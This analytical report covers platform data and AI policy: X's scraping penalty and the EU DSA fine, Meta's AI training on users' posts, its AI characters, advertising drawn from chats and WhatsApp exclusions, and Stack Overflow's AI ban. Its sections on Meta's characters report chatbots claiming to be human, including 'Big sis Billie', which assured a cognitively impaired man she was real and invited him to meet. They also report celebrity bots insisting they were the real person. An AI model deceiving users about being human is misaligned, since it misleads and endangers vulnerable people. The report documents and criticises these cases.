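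The sum is liquidated damages, an amount the parties fix in advance so that the injured side need not prove its loss. A federal court had just dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate because the only losses X could identify came from the group's published criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The Knight Institute (2024) thought the new clause was related to that dismissal and warned that it would stifle research.

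X gives a different reason in the clause's opening, "Protecting our users' data and our system resources is important to us", quoted by Telman (2024) in *Twitter's New Liquidated Damages Clause*. Limiting bulk collection fits that purpose, but X applies the same price to a company that wants to build a rival chatbot and to an academic who wants to count bots and then destroy the data. Exempting research under privacy conditions would have served the stated purpose better.

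Courts may not enforce the clause. US courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of loss, and in the Bright Data case a federal judge had already rejected X's attempt to use its terms to control the copying of public posts. Researchers may still prefer not to pay for a court challenge.

### Article 40 and the fine

European law takes some of this decision away from X. Article 40(12) of the DSA requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. Under the same article, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data, following rules that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. Regulators were still preparing for the first of those requests in May 2026, according to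 the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers. It was the Commission's first penalty under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The obstruction accounted for €40 million of the fine, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026).

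The Commission found that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, set low limits on the amount and duration of access, and banned independent data collection in its terms. It also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk". Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that platforms may not use prices to restrict research or turn researchers away because of where they work or live.

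X also argued that the data was confidential. Bekavac and Palmieri think the facts contradict this, because X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. Their point is persuasive about X's motives, but it doesn't show that the data is harmless, and researchers who receive it still need to store it securely.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these faults. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised faster screening and free access, and agreed to change its terms to let eligible researchers scrape public data. Those researchers will then no longer breach the terms by scraping, so the €15,000 clause should not apply to them. X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises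 the Commission had considered the plan insufficient, partly because it found the audit measures weak.

X has promised not to sue eligible researchers for breach of contract over scraping, but it has not promised to let their software through its technical blocks. Article 40 does not help researchers who study bots outside the EU unless their work also bears on risks inside the EU.

Free access can also be incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri tested the official research tools of Meta and TikTok. They ran controlled accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post the accounts were shown, and then looked for the same posts through the tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% had become unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The tools also left out labels that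 mark AI-made content.

Gaps like these would especially distort a study of bots. New bot accounts often have few followers, and the ones a platform catches disappear from the data, so a researcher would undercount bots without knowing by how much. X's tool may be better, but X has promised nothing that rules out the same gaps. If the auditor only checks that X has an application form and answers applications promptly, X will pass. Repeating the controlled-account test on X would show how much of what users see reaches researchers.

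X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and a lot of evidence. If the court annulled the whole decision, X would presumably no longer be bound by the plan it agreed to in July, but Article 40 would still apply.

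## Meta's training on Facebook and Instagram posts, and its AI characters

Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and builds its own AI models, so it can train them on users' posts without selling the posts to anyone. Companies that buy Reddit's posts sign contracts with conditions on deletion and privacy, but Meta's internal use involves no such contract and no sale price that would indicate what the posts are worth. Any limits have to come from Meta or the authorities, and European regulators and courts have examined the practice most closely.

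### The pause and the restart

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for both Meta and X, that it planned to train its language models on adults' public posts. The regulator raised concerns. On 6 June noyb, an Austrian privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the authorities in 11 countries, and eight days later Meta paused the plan. Meta said it was "disappointed" because it had kept regulators informed since March and acted on their comments, according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024).

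The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for a common position. The board's December 2024 opinion set out general criteria for judging AI training but did not rule on Meta's plan. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start the training on 27 May.

The plan covered public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions from adults' accounts, including old ones. A notice to users, reproduced by PPC Land (2025) in a translated court judgment, said this meant "all the public information you've shared" since opening the account. The plan excluded private WhatsApp conversations, according to Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). It included what people type to Meta AI, the company's chatbot. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that Meta uses these chats regardless of the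 user's age, but only uses posts by adults.

Meta also uses the posts outside Facebook and Instagram. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) notes that they help train Llama, a family of models that Meta has let outsiders download. If a court later found the training unlawful, Meta could stop using a Llama model but could not recall copies that others had downloaded.

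### What the objection form covers

Instead of asking Europeans for consent, Meta told them they could object through a form or make their posts private. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) credits the regulator's involvement with a simpler form, a longer notice period, clearer notifications, and filters on both the training data and the model's output. These changes improve on the 2024 plan, but the form still has gaps.

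Malta's regulator, the IDPC, warned in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* that users had to object before the end of May 2025 to keep their past posts out of the training. A later objection can affect only later training.

Goodwin says the opt-out covers only what the user personally published. Suppose Lena lived in Dublin, and her sister had publicly thanked the shop that sold Lena her hearing aids. Lena's objection would not by itself cover that post. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, found a separate option concerning third parties, but Lena would have to know about the post before she could act.

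Objecting may also have become slightly harder. Goodwin reported in 2025 that users did not have to give a reason. In October 2026 Cole described Instagram users who had to write one, though Meta approved their objections. Cole, whose accounts are based in the US, saw the option to object only when using software that made the connection appear to come from London, and the form then returned an error.

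Meta does not appear to have published how many Europeans objected to AI training on their posts. That number would show only how many people found the objection form. To check that the form works, an auditor would have to sample the objections and search the training data of later models for those people's posts.

### The Cologne ruling

Meta's legal ground for the training in Europe is "legitimate interest". The company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and pass the same balancing test that X faces. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, argued that Meta did not meet these conditions, and on 12 May 2025 it asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block the training. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training started.

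The court accepted that building AI was a legitimate interest. noyb's best argument against this is a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest to personalise advertising without users' consent. noyb argues that if Meta needs consent to show Lena a personalised advertisement, it should need consent to put 20 years of her posts into a model. The comparison has a weakness, because an advertising profile exists to single Lena out, while a training run uses her posts to learn language in general. On the other hand, she can have her advertising profile corrected or deleted.

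The Cologne judges found the training necessary because it requires very large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise, so no less intrusive method would be equally effective. Schrems disagrees, saying in The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data* that consent from 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users would be "clearly sufficient" for learning EU languages. Posts from those 40 million people would probably be enough for German or French, but his case is weaker for a language like Maltese, which has only about half a million speakers. The legal test also favours Meta, because an alternative must work equally well, not just well enough.

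The balance of interests depended largely on the posts being public. The court reasoned that search engines could already find them, and that Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses and given users two ways to opt out. The comparison with search engines overlooks an important difference, since a search engine can drop a page when its author deletes it. Malta's regulator also doubted that AI training was compatible with people's original purpose in sharing their posts.

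The hardest part of the ruling concerns sensitive information, such as health details, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Lena can make her hearing loss public, but her sister's post reveals it without her involvement. The judges held that in such cases the stricter protection applies only once the person it describes asks Meta to remove the information. This makes training workable, but the protection then depends on requests from the people least likely to know that they appear in the data.

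The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from separate services without consent. Meta puts Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set, but according to PwC, the court found that this was not combining data under the Act because Meta does not match up one person's data from the two services.

Freshfields (2025), a law firm, called the decision convincing. But the judges had examined the case only in summary, as courts do with requests for urgent orders, and although they refused the order, the association could still bring a full case.

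### What has been decided since

No court appears to have ruled after a full trial on whether Meta's training is lawful. Just before the training began, Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened urgent proceedings, hoping to protect Germans for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The commissioner dropped the proceedings after the Cologne ruling. In August 2025, a German court in Schleswig refused a Dutch foundation's request for an injunction because the foundation had waited too long to claim urgency.

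The consumer association told Computer Weekly that it was considering whether to continue its main case. noyb had threatened a European class action, but its *Annual Report 2025 out now!* (2026) mentions only the warning letter to Meta and describes a credit agency as the target of its first collective case.

The Irish regulator decided one of noyb's 2024 complaints on 16 March 2026, and noyb lists it as lost. noyb's *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* lists a parallel complaint, filed with the Norwegian Consumer Council, as pending, but the page's latest entry is from May 2025, so that case may have ended since. The Irish decision counts in Meta's favour, but it does not bind the courts, and the same regulator had negotiated the safeguards with Meta before training began.

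EU governments may settle the question of the legal ground themselves. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new Article 88bis would state that companies can develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the same governments had opposed such an article six months earlier.

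In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the text "a digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that AI companies' profits would typically take priority over privacy. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) considers it less drastic, because companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights and honour objections. This reading fits how legitimate interest works elsewhere in the GDPR. But noyb is right that the promised right to object adds little, because Europeans already have it. The article would mainly help Meta by removing the argument that AI training always needs consent. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, so the text may still change.

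In the US, people have fewer ways to object and have turned to narrower laws. Facebook and Instagram users in Illinois accuse Meta of breaking the state's biometric data law by taking facial data from their photos to train AI. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta wants a judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their particular photos. They may well be unable to, since Meta has the records that could prove it.

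### Meta as a scraper

Meta has also tried to collect material from outside its own platforms. In October 2026 it published terms for business accounts that would have let it copy content from websites linked to those accounts and use it to develop and train its products. News publishers, many of which have Facebook pages, protested. A day after the first report, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the use to "advertising and business products", and it then postponed the terms (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). Courts in Norway and Brazil issued preliminary orders against the terms. On 5 November Meta paused the change indefinitely. Britain's competition authority is investigating whether Meta was abusing a dominant position.

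Two years earlier, Meta had been suing the scraping company Bright Data for copying its public pages. When Meta dropped the suit, one guess, in a commentary posted by Willison (2024), was that it now cared more about getting data for AI than about stopping scrapers, since a win could later help others sue Meta. The 2026 terms fit that guess, because they would have given Meta, by contract, the kind of access to other people's pages that it had tried to deny Bright Data.

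Small businesses would have had little choice, because a shop that depends on Instagram for customers cannot easily refuse new terms. A newspaper that accepts them may be granting rights to articles by freelancers who never agreed.

### AI characters among the users

In September 2023 Meta also introduced 28 AI characters with names, personalities and profiles on Instagram and Facebook, where they posted AI-generated pictures. Some had the faces of celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Kendall Jenner. Meta dropped the celebrity versions in 2024 but left other profiles online, and it opened AI Studio, a tool that let users make their own characters.

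Few people noticed Meta's old AI profiles until the end of December 2024, when Connor Hayes, a Meta vice-president, told the *Financial Times* that he expected AI characters to exist on the platforms much as accounts do, with biographies, profile pictures and posts. Readers then looked for such characters and found some of the old profiles. The best known was "Liv", which presented itself as a Black, queer mother of two. It told a *Washington Post* columnist that its creators included no Black people, but it may have invented the answer, since chatbots have no reliable knowledge of who made them.

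Users also found that they could not block the characters. Meta deleted the profiles in early January 2025. It said that people had managed them as part of an early experiment, and that it was removing them to fix the blocking problem.

Liv's profile was labeled as an AI managed by Meta, an important difference from the Zurich bots on Reddit, which pretended to be real people. But the label did not resolve the objection that a company had made up a Black woman's family life to keep people chatting. Users also could not block Liv the way they could block other users.

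### The internal rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff what its chatbots were allowed to say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. It permitted chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also let them write false statements about real people if they said the statements were untrue, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

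Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Several departments had approved the text, which is hard to reconcile with calling the passages mistakes. Meta did not publish the revised version, so outsiders cannot check what the rules now permit.

On the same day, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey with cognitive problems. A Meta character called "Big sis Billie" had flirted with him on Messenger, assured him she was real, and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later. The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages. Reuters found nothing in Meta's internal rules that prohibited a chatbot from claiming to be a person or proposing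 a meeting.

The US Federal Trade Commission responded in September 2025 by ordering seven companies to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. The seven were Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, Character.AI, xAI and Google's parent company. The agency asked how the companies approve characters, test them for harm to children, make money from engagement, and use what people tell the chatbots. Such orders are used to gather information for a study, and receiving one is not an accusation of wrongdoing. The FTC published an earlier study of social platforms in September 2024, based on orders it sent in December 2020.

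Meta made changes sooner on its own. In late August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them, and would limit teenagers to certain characters. In October it promised parents a way to switch off teenagers' private chats with characters. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers would lose access to characters until a new version was ready. This included users who gave an adult birthday but whom its software judged to be under age. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant.

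The January measure protects teenagers more than the earlier ones because it stops them from opening the characters, so the protection does not depend on how well the characters are trained to behave. How much it protects them depends on how accurately Meta estimates their ages. With parents' consent, outside researchers could test how many teenagers can still reach a character. The measure does not protect adults like Wongbandue.

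### From a conversation to an advertisement

Since 16 December 2025 Meta has used conversations with its AI to choose advertisements and recommend posts. It announced the change on 1 October, but initially left out the EU, the UK and South Korea. Suppose Lena, in the US, asks Meta AI which television has the clearest captions:

1. Meta's software processes the conversation, whether she types or speaks, and infers an interest in televisions. Meta's own example was a chat about hiking that leads to advertisements for boots.
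2. Meta adds this interest to what it already knows from her likes, follows and clicks. It can apply it across the accounts she has linked in its Accounts Center. A WhatsApp account counts only if she has linked it.
3. A company that makes televisions pays Meta to find likely buyers. It does not receive Lena's conversation.
4. When there is space for an advertisement in her feed, Meta runs an automatic auction, which weighs each advertiser's bid against the chance that she will respond. Her question has raised that chance, so the television company is more likely to win.
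5. If she clicks, Meta records that too and uses it in later auctions.

Lena can adjust her advertising preferences or stop using the assistant, but Meta gave her no separate way to refuse this use of her chats. The company says people already expect their activity to shape what they see. That is true of likes, but people tell a chatbot things they would not post, and they may think of these chats as closer to private messages.

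Meta promises not to use chats about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects for advertising. The promise should cover a question about hearing aids. It is less clear whether it covers a question about captions, which may reveal just as much about Lena's hearing but seem to be about televisions.

Researchers could test the promise by opening pairs of new accounts that behave identically except in what they ask Meta AI, and comparing the ads each account gets. But Meta's ban on fake accounts covers such test accounts, which makes it harder to check how the company uses conversations with its AI characters and assistant. Volunteers could instead share the ads they see, as they did for a New York University project until Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in 2021, citing privacy.

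### One rule for users and another for Meta

Meta took down about a billion fake Facebook accounts in the first three months of 2025, many of them within minutes of registration. It treats its own AI differently:

| | Other people's accounts and content | Meta's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Facebook users must be real people using their everyday names; Instagram allows pseudonyms but bans impersonation | Characters can have invented names, families and life stories |
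| Labels | Users must disclose realistic AI-made video and audio; Meta adds a label when it detects AI images | Characters carry an AI label, but "Big sis Billie" still claimed to be real |
| Reporting | Users report a stranger's account, and Meta judges the stranger | Users report a character's message, and Meta judges its own product |
| Blocking | Users can block any ordinary account | The 2023 profiles could not be blocked; the Meta AI assistant came without an off switch, though users can mute it |

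Meta justifies treating its AI characters differently from fake accounts mainly on the grounds of disclosure. Fake accounts deceive people, often to cheat them, while the characters are labeled as software. This explains most of the difference in the identity rule, since characters like the cartoon dungeon master don't cheat people out of money. The justification fails when a character contradicts its label, as Billie did, and Meta could forbid its chatbots from making such claims.

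Reuters reported in late August 2025 that chatbots made with Meta's tools had posed as Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without permission, and that some had insisted they were the real person. A Meta employee had made at least three of the bots. Meta allowed labeled parodies, and it deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before the report appeared.

Meta's central control over its AI characters is another reason to treat them differently from fake accounts. Meta cannot supervise what a billion fake accounts write, but it can correct all its characters at once by changing one set of rules. The internal document weakens this argument, because it shows that Meta's rules allowed conversations with children that the company would punish an adult user for starting.

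Meta could also argue that people choose to talk to its characters, which is mostly true. But *Business Insider* reported in July 2025 that characters made in AI Studio could send unprompted follow-up messages to users who had written to them at least five times in the previous 14 days. The characters stopped if the user didn't reply to the first follow-up, which is a sensible limit. Since December 2025, however, Meta has had another reason to revive conversations, because it can use what people say in them to help sell advertisements.

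Meta reports every quarter how many fake accounts it removes and how many it found before anyone complained. It could report similarly on its AI characters by publishing the number of reports it received, the share it upheld, how long it took to act, and how often a character claimed to be human.

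## Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp

Meta also decides which other companies' AI can reach people on WhatsApp, its messaging service with about 3 billion users. For most of 2025, people could chat there with ChatGPT and several smaller assistants. Meta then shut these rivals out and kept its own assistant, Meta AI. In June 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to let the rivals back in for free.

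### The October 2025 terms

Companies connect their own systems to WhatsApp through its business API. An airline, for example, might use it to answer questions about a delayed flight. AI companies used it to offer general-purpose assistants, where the chatbot is itself the product. Anyone could message ChatGPT as they would a friend, and OpenAI reported that 50 million people did, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*.

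On 15 October 2025 Meta added a clause to the WhatsApp Business API's terms that bars "AI Providers", including developers of large language models and general-purpose assistants, from using the API to offer their technology when AI is the main function of the service. Meta decides "in its sole discretion" whether it is, according to the clause as reproduced by 9to5Mac. The ban spared AI that only supports another business, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* (2025) explains, so an airline could keep its customer-service chatbot.

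The ban took effect on 15 January 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their chatbots, and in most countries Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

### Italy, Brazil and the fee

Two national authorities acted before the European Commission did. Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp when it widened the case to cover the new terms, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rivals in Italy. Brazil's authority also obtained an exemption. Kirkwood attributes the Commission's slower pace partly to the stricter legal test it must meet.

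Meta responded by charging AI companies, which from 16 February 2026 paid $0.0691 for each reply to a user in Italy, Neowin reported. In March Meta readmitted rivals for 12 months in the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Rivals there paid €0.0490 to €0.1323 per reply, depending on the country, according to Dataconomy. AI Productivity's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe and Brazil* gives a price of $0.0625 for Brazil, but this small site is the only source for that figure.

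Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) confirms the dates and lists the countries. Meta permits general-purpose assistants only where the law requires it to, so a user's choice depends on their country code:

| Market | Access for rival assistants | Charge per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Kept open by the national order | $0.0691 from 16 February 2026, free since 13 May |
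| Rest of the EEA | Closed on 15 January, reopened in March | €0.0490–€0.1323 from 11 March, free since 13 May |
| Brazil | Kept open by the national exemption | $0.0625 since 11 March |
| Türkiye | Open since 15 October 2026 | Free |
| Everywhere else, including the US and the UK | Closed | None |

By this account, Meta stopped charging in Europe almost four weeks before the Commission's order. Officials still described the fee as current when they announced the order in June, so Meta may have cancelled the charges later and backdated the change. Either way, the order bars Meta from bringing back the fee while the investigation continues.

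### The order of 9 June

The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December 2025, after complaints from the Californian company behind the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). It sent Meta formal objections in February and, after Meta introduced the fee, a second set in April. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025.

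The order is an interim measure, a temporary order made before the Commission has decided whether a company broke the law. To impose one, the Commission must show that the company appears at first sight to be breaking competition law, and that there is an urgent risk of serious damage to competition that a later decision could not repair.

The Commission has used this power only twice since the current rules took effect in 2004, first against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. A full investigation takes almost four years on average, according to a study that Kirkwood cites. The Commission's case over Google's shopping service began in 2010 and did not end in the courts until 2024.

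Interim measures let the European Commission act sooner, but on less evidence. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out three findings.

The Commission found that WhatsApp has given Meta a dominant position among consumer messaging apps in the EEA since at least January 2023. The law firm Steptoe attributes this finding to WhatsApp's many European users and to network effects, which make it hard for people to leave an app that all their contacts use. EU law allows a company to hold a dominant position but not to abuse it.

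EU law rarely forces a dominant company to share what it has built. If the company has never given rivals access, the European Commission generally has to prove that they cannot compete without it. Steptoe notes that the test is easier to meet when a company withdraws access it has already granted, and the Commission treated Meta's ban as a withdrawal.

One objection to this approach is that companies may hesitate to open a service if they cannot close it again. The objection carries less weight here because Meta kept the API open to airlines and shops while shutting out the companies whose main product competes with Meta AI.

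**Irreparable harm.** People are choosing their AI assistants now, and an assistant that gains users early also gains data and income it can use to improve. A Commission fine on Meta in 2029 would not bring back the users a start-up lost in 2026, and the start-up might no longer exist by then.

The Commission also concluded that the March fee did not solve the problem, because it was in practice equivalent to the ban. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" in her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). She gave no figures, as Chan (2026) pointed out in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

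Meta's published prices make her conclusion plausible. If Lena, the invented hearing-aid user, lived in Dublin and asked a rival assistant ten questions a day on WhatsApp, and each answer arrived as one message, the assistant's maker would owe Meta about €15 a month at the lowest European rate and almost €40 at the highest. Splitting each answer into three messages would triple the fee. A company with a free chatbot could hardly earn that back from one user. Any fee Meta charged its own assistant would only move money within Meta.

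The airline paid nothing for the same kind of message. Until the end of September 2026, Meta did not charge ordinary businesses for replying to customers, according to its *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). The spring fee therefore did not reflect the general cost of delivering a reply.

Under the same price list, an ordinary business in Brazil has paid about 0.68 US cents to deliver a reply since October, after a free monthly allowance of 1,000. AI companies there still pay, and their reported fee is about nine times as high. Meta also sells businesses a ready-made AI agent for an estimated 4 to 5 cents per message, which covers both the AI's work and delivery. A rival in Brazil thus pays Meta more to deliver an answer than an ordinary business pays Meta to write and deliver one. Meta may be selling its agent cheaply to attract customers, but that would make it harder to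 argue that the higher fee only covers costs.

### Meta's defence

Meta has given several reasons for its policy. It first said it had designed the API for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. The Commission replied that the terms had contained no such limit before October 2025. Ribera compared the assistants to online travel agents, which also use WhatsApp to serve their users. The comparison is fair because someone who asks ChatGPT a question is OpenAI's customer in much the same way.

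A WhatsApp spokesperson told Reuters that chatbots had put "a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals* reports that Meta repeated the point in February 2026.

Rival chatbots may have put technical pressure on WhatsApp. A passenger usually stops messaging an airline after getting an answer, while a conversation with a chatbot can go on all day, and 50 million people had been using ChatGPT on WhatsApp. But the Commission's full decision, published on 20 October, rejected technical pressure as a reason for excluding rivals, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

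A message limit for all senders would have dealt with the strain more directly. The ban instead applied to a small assistant with a thousand users and spared a bank's support bot with a million. Meta could back up its claim with data, since its billing system now puts messages from AI companies in a separate category, but it does not appear to have published any traffic figures.

Meta said the Commission wrongly assumed that the API was "a key distribution channel" for chatbots. In a statement quoted by Total Telecom, it said people can find AI through "app stores, operating systems, devices, websites, and industry partnerships". The Commission rejected the claim that rivals do not need WhatsApp and stressed the position of small companies and newcomers.

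This is Meta's best argument, at least as it applies to OpenAI. ChatGPT is famous, has its own app, and would survive without WhatsApp. A little-known start-up gains more from an app that its potential users already open every day.

Comparing Italy with Spain could help show how much rival assistants depend on WhatsApp. Between 15 January and 15 February 2026, rivals could still use WhatsApp for free in Italy, while Meta shut them out in Spain. If a small assistant's total number of users, including those on its own app and website, fell in Spain but held steady in Italy, that would suggest it depended on WhatsApp. If its Spanish users moved to its app, Meta would be largely right. A month is short, and the two countries differ in other ways, but this evidence would be much better than either side's general claims. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

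Chan reported that when the Commission issued its order, Meta said OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid business product for free. Meta called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay".

Ribera answered that the Commission was only asking Meta to return to its earlier practice, and that the Commission's rules applied regardless of a company's nationality. Half of the complainants were American. She also expected some of Europe's roughly 6,700 AI start-ups to use the access to WhatsApp.

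The subsidy argument was weak in June. Businesses paid Meta for other messages, such as advertisements, but their replies to customers were free, so the order gave AI companies the same terms. The argument has been stronger since 1 October, because a shop in Germany now pays for each reply after the first 1,000 in a month, while an AI company of any size pays nothing for replies to Germans.

Charging both the same rate would remove the unfairness and would probably not drive assistants away if European rates are near Brazil's 0.68 cents. But the order restores the October 2025 terms, under which replies were free, so the Commission would presumably have to change it before Meta could charge AI companies even the ordinary price.

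### The appeal

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not by itself suspend the order. Meta must comply until the Commission reaches a final decision or until June 2029, whichever comes first, or risk a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue. No ruling on the appeal appears to have become public by early December 2026.

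Steptoe expects Meta to dispute that the case is urgent and that the harm is irreparable. Meta has a precedent in the case of IMS Health, a company that sells data on medicine sales. The Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health in 2001, but the court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission later withdrew them. However, IMS Health had refused to license something it had not previously shared with competitors, whereas Meta withdrew access its rivals already had.

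Even if Meta loses the appeal, it could still win the main case, in which the Commission has to prove the abuse fully. Steptoe thinks the decisive issue will be whether assistants need the API or merely find it attractive. This conflicts slightly with the firm's point that an easier test should apply when access is withdrawn, and the court may have to decide which test to use. If the stricter test applies, Meta's argument that assistants have other ways to reach users becomes much more important.

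The Commission could not simply rely on the Digital Markets Act. The Act already requires WhatsApp to work with competing messaging services, but Steptoe notes that none of the Act's duties quite fits AI assistants on a business API.

### Whether the ban protected users

Meta's public reasons concerned the API's purpose, its capacity and who should pay for it. They do not appear to have included user protection. The closest thing to a user protection was another part of the October 2025 update, which restricted AI companies from using WhatsApp to develop or train their models, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp Bans AI Bots like OpenAI and Perplexity* (2025).

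That restriction could protect people who do not want their messages used to train AI. But Meta could have achieved this without a ban, by admitting assistants on condition that they did not train on what users wrote. There is also little reason to think Meta is more careful with these conversations than its rivals, since in many countries it uses people's chats with Meta AI to choose their advertisements. The European Commission's order may have weakened the protection, because it restores the terms that applied before the update. The Commission did not say in its announcement whether the training restriction survives.

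It would be reasonable to worry that a little-known company with a chatbot on WhatsApp might sell what people tell the chatbot about their health, or that the chatbot might flirt with teenagers. Unwanted messages are a smaller danger than they were in the Zurich experiment on Reddit, because an assistant can freely answer only people who have written to it in the past 24 hours, and other messages require the person's prior agreement.

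WhatsApp already requires every business on the service to restrict messages by age where the law requires it, follow health-data rules, and not share one customer's chat with another. Because these rules concern what a company does, Meta can remove a company that breaks them and leave the others alone.

Meta's conduct since January does not suggest a hidden safety motive either. The March fee did not make any chatbot safer. Meta admits general-purpose assistants in Milan but not in London because Italian and EU authorities intervened, although any danger they posed would be the same in both cities.

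For a genuine safety case, Meta would need evidence about the particular company it wanted to exclude. If it suspected that a small assistant was selling users' health questions to insurers, that evidence could be test messages that later turned up in an insurer's files. Meta would also need to explain why a lesser step, such as a deadline to stop, was not enough, and it would have to treat an airline's bot the same way if the airline did the same thing.

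Meta would need much more evidence to justify excluding all general-purpose assistants. It would have to show that they harm people more often than customer-service bots do, and that no rule about conduct could separate the safe ones from the rest. Meta AI belongs to the same category, so Meta would also need to show that its own assistant does better on the same tests. That would be difficult because Meta's internal rules, which Reuters published in 2025, allowed "sensual" conversations with children.

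EU judges have been sceptical of safety arguments from dominant companies. Hilti, which makes nail guns, argued that it had tried to keep competitors' nails from its customers because those nails were unsafe. In 1991 the court held that public authorities should deal with dangerous products, not a dominant company acting on its own initiative.

Meta would have a somewhat better case than Hilti, because the harm would happen on its own service and it might notice it before any regulator did. That would justify suspending one dangerous chatbot quickly. But the suspended company would be asking its competitor to reconsider, so it would need an independent body to appeal to.

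## Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers and its sale of human ones

Volunteers wrote the main rule on AI at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, whereas Meta alone wrote the rule that shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. The volunteers went on strike in 2023 when the company that owns Stack Overflow restricted how they enforced their rule.

Stack Exchange, Inc. owns Stack Overflow and runs more than 170 other question-and-answer sites. The investment firm Prosus bought the company for $1.8 billion in 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stack Overflow inks AI partnership with Google Cloud* (2024). Readers vote answers up or down so that the best appear first, and contributors whose posts earn votes gain powers to edit, close and delete other people's posts. Each community also elects a few moderators, who can suspend users and, like the other contributors,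 are unpaid.

Contributors publish their posts under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA. It lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the text, provided they credit the author and release any adaptations on the same terms.

### The ban of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five days later, the Stack Overflow moderators who had been on the site over the weekend banned posts written with it. They called the ban temporary because they felt that such a small group had no right to impose a permanent one. Users then voted overwhelmingly for the ban, and the company let each of its sites set its own policy on AI.

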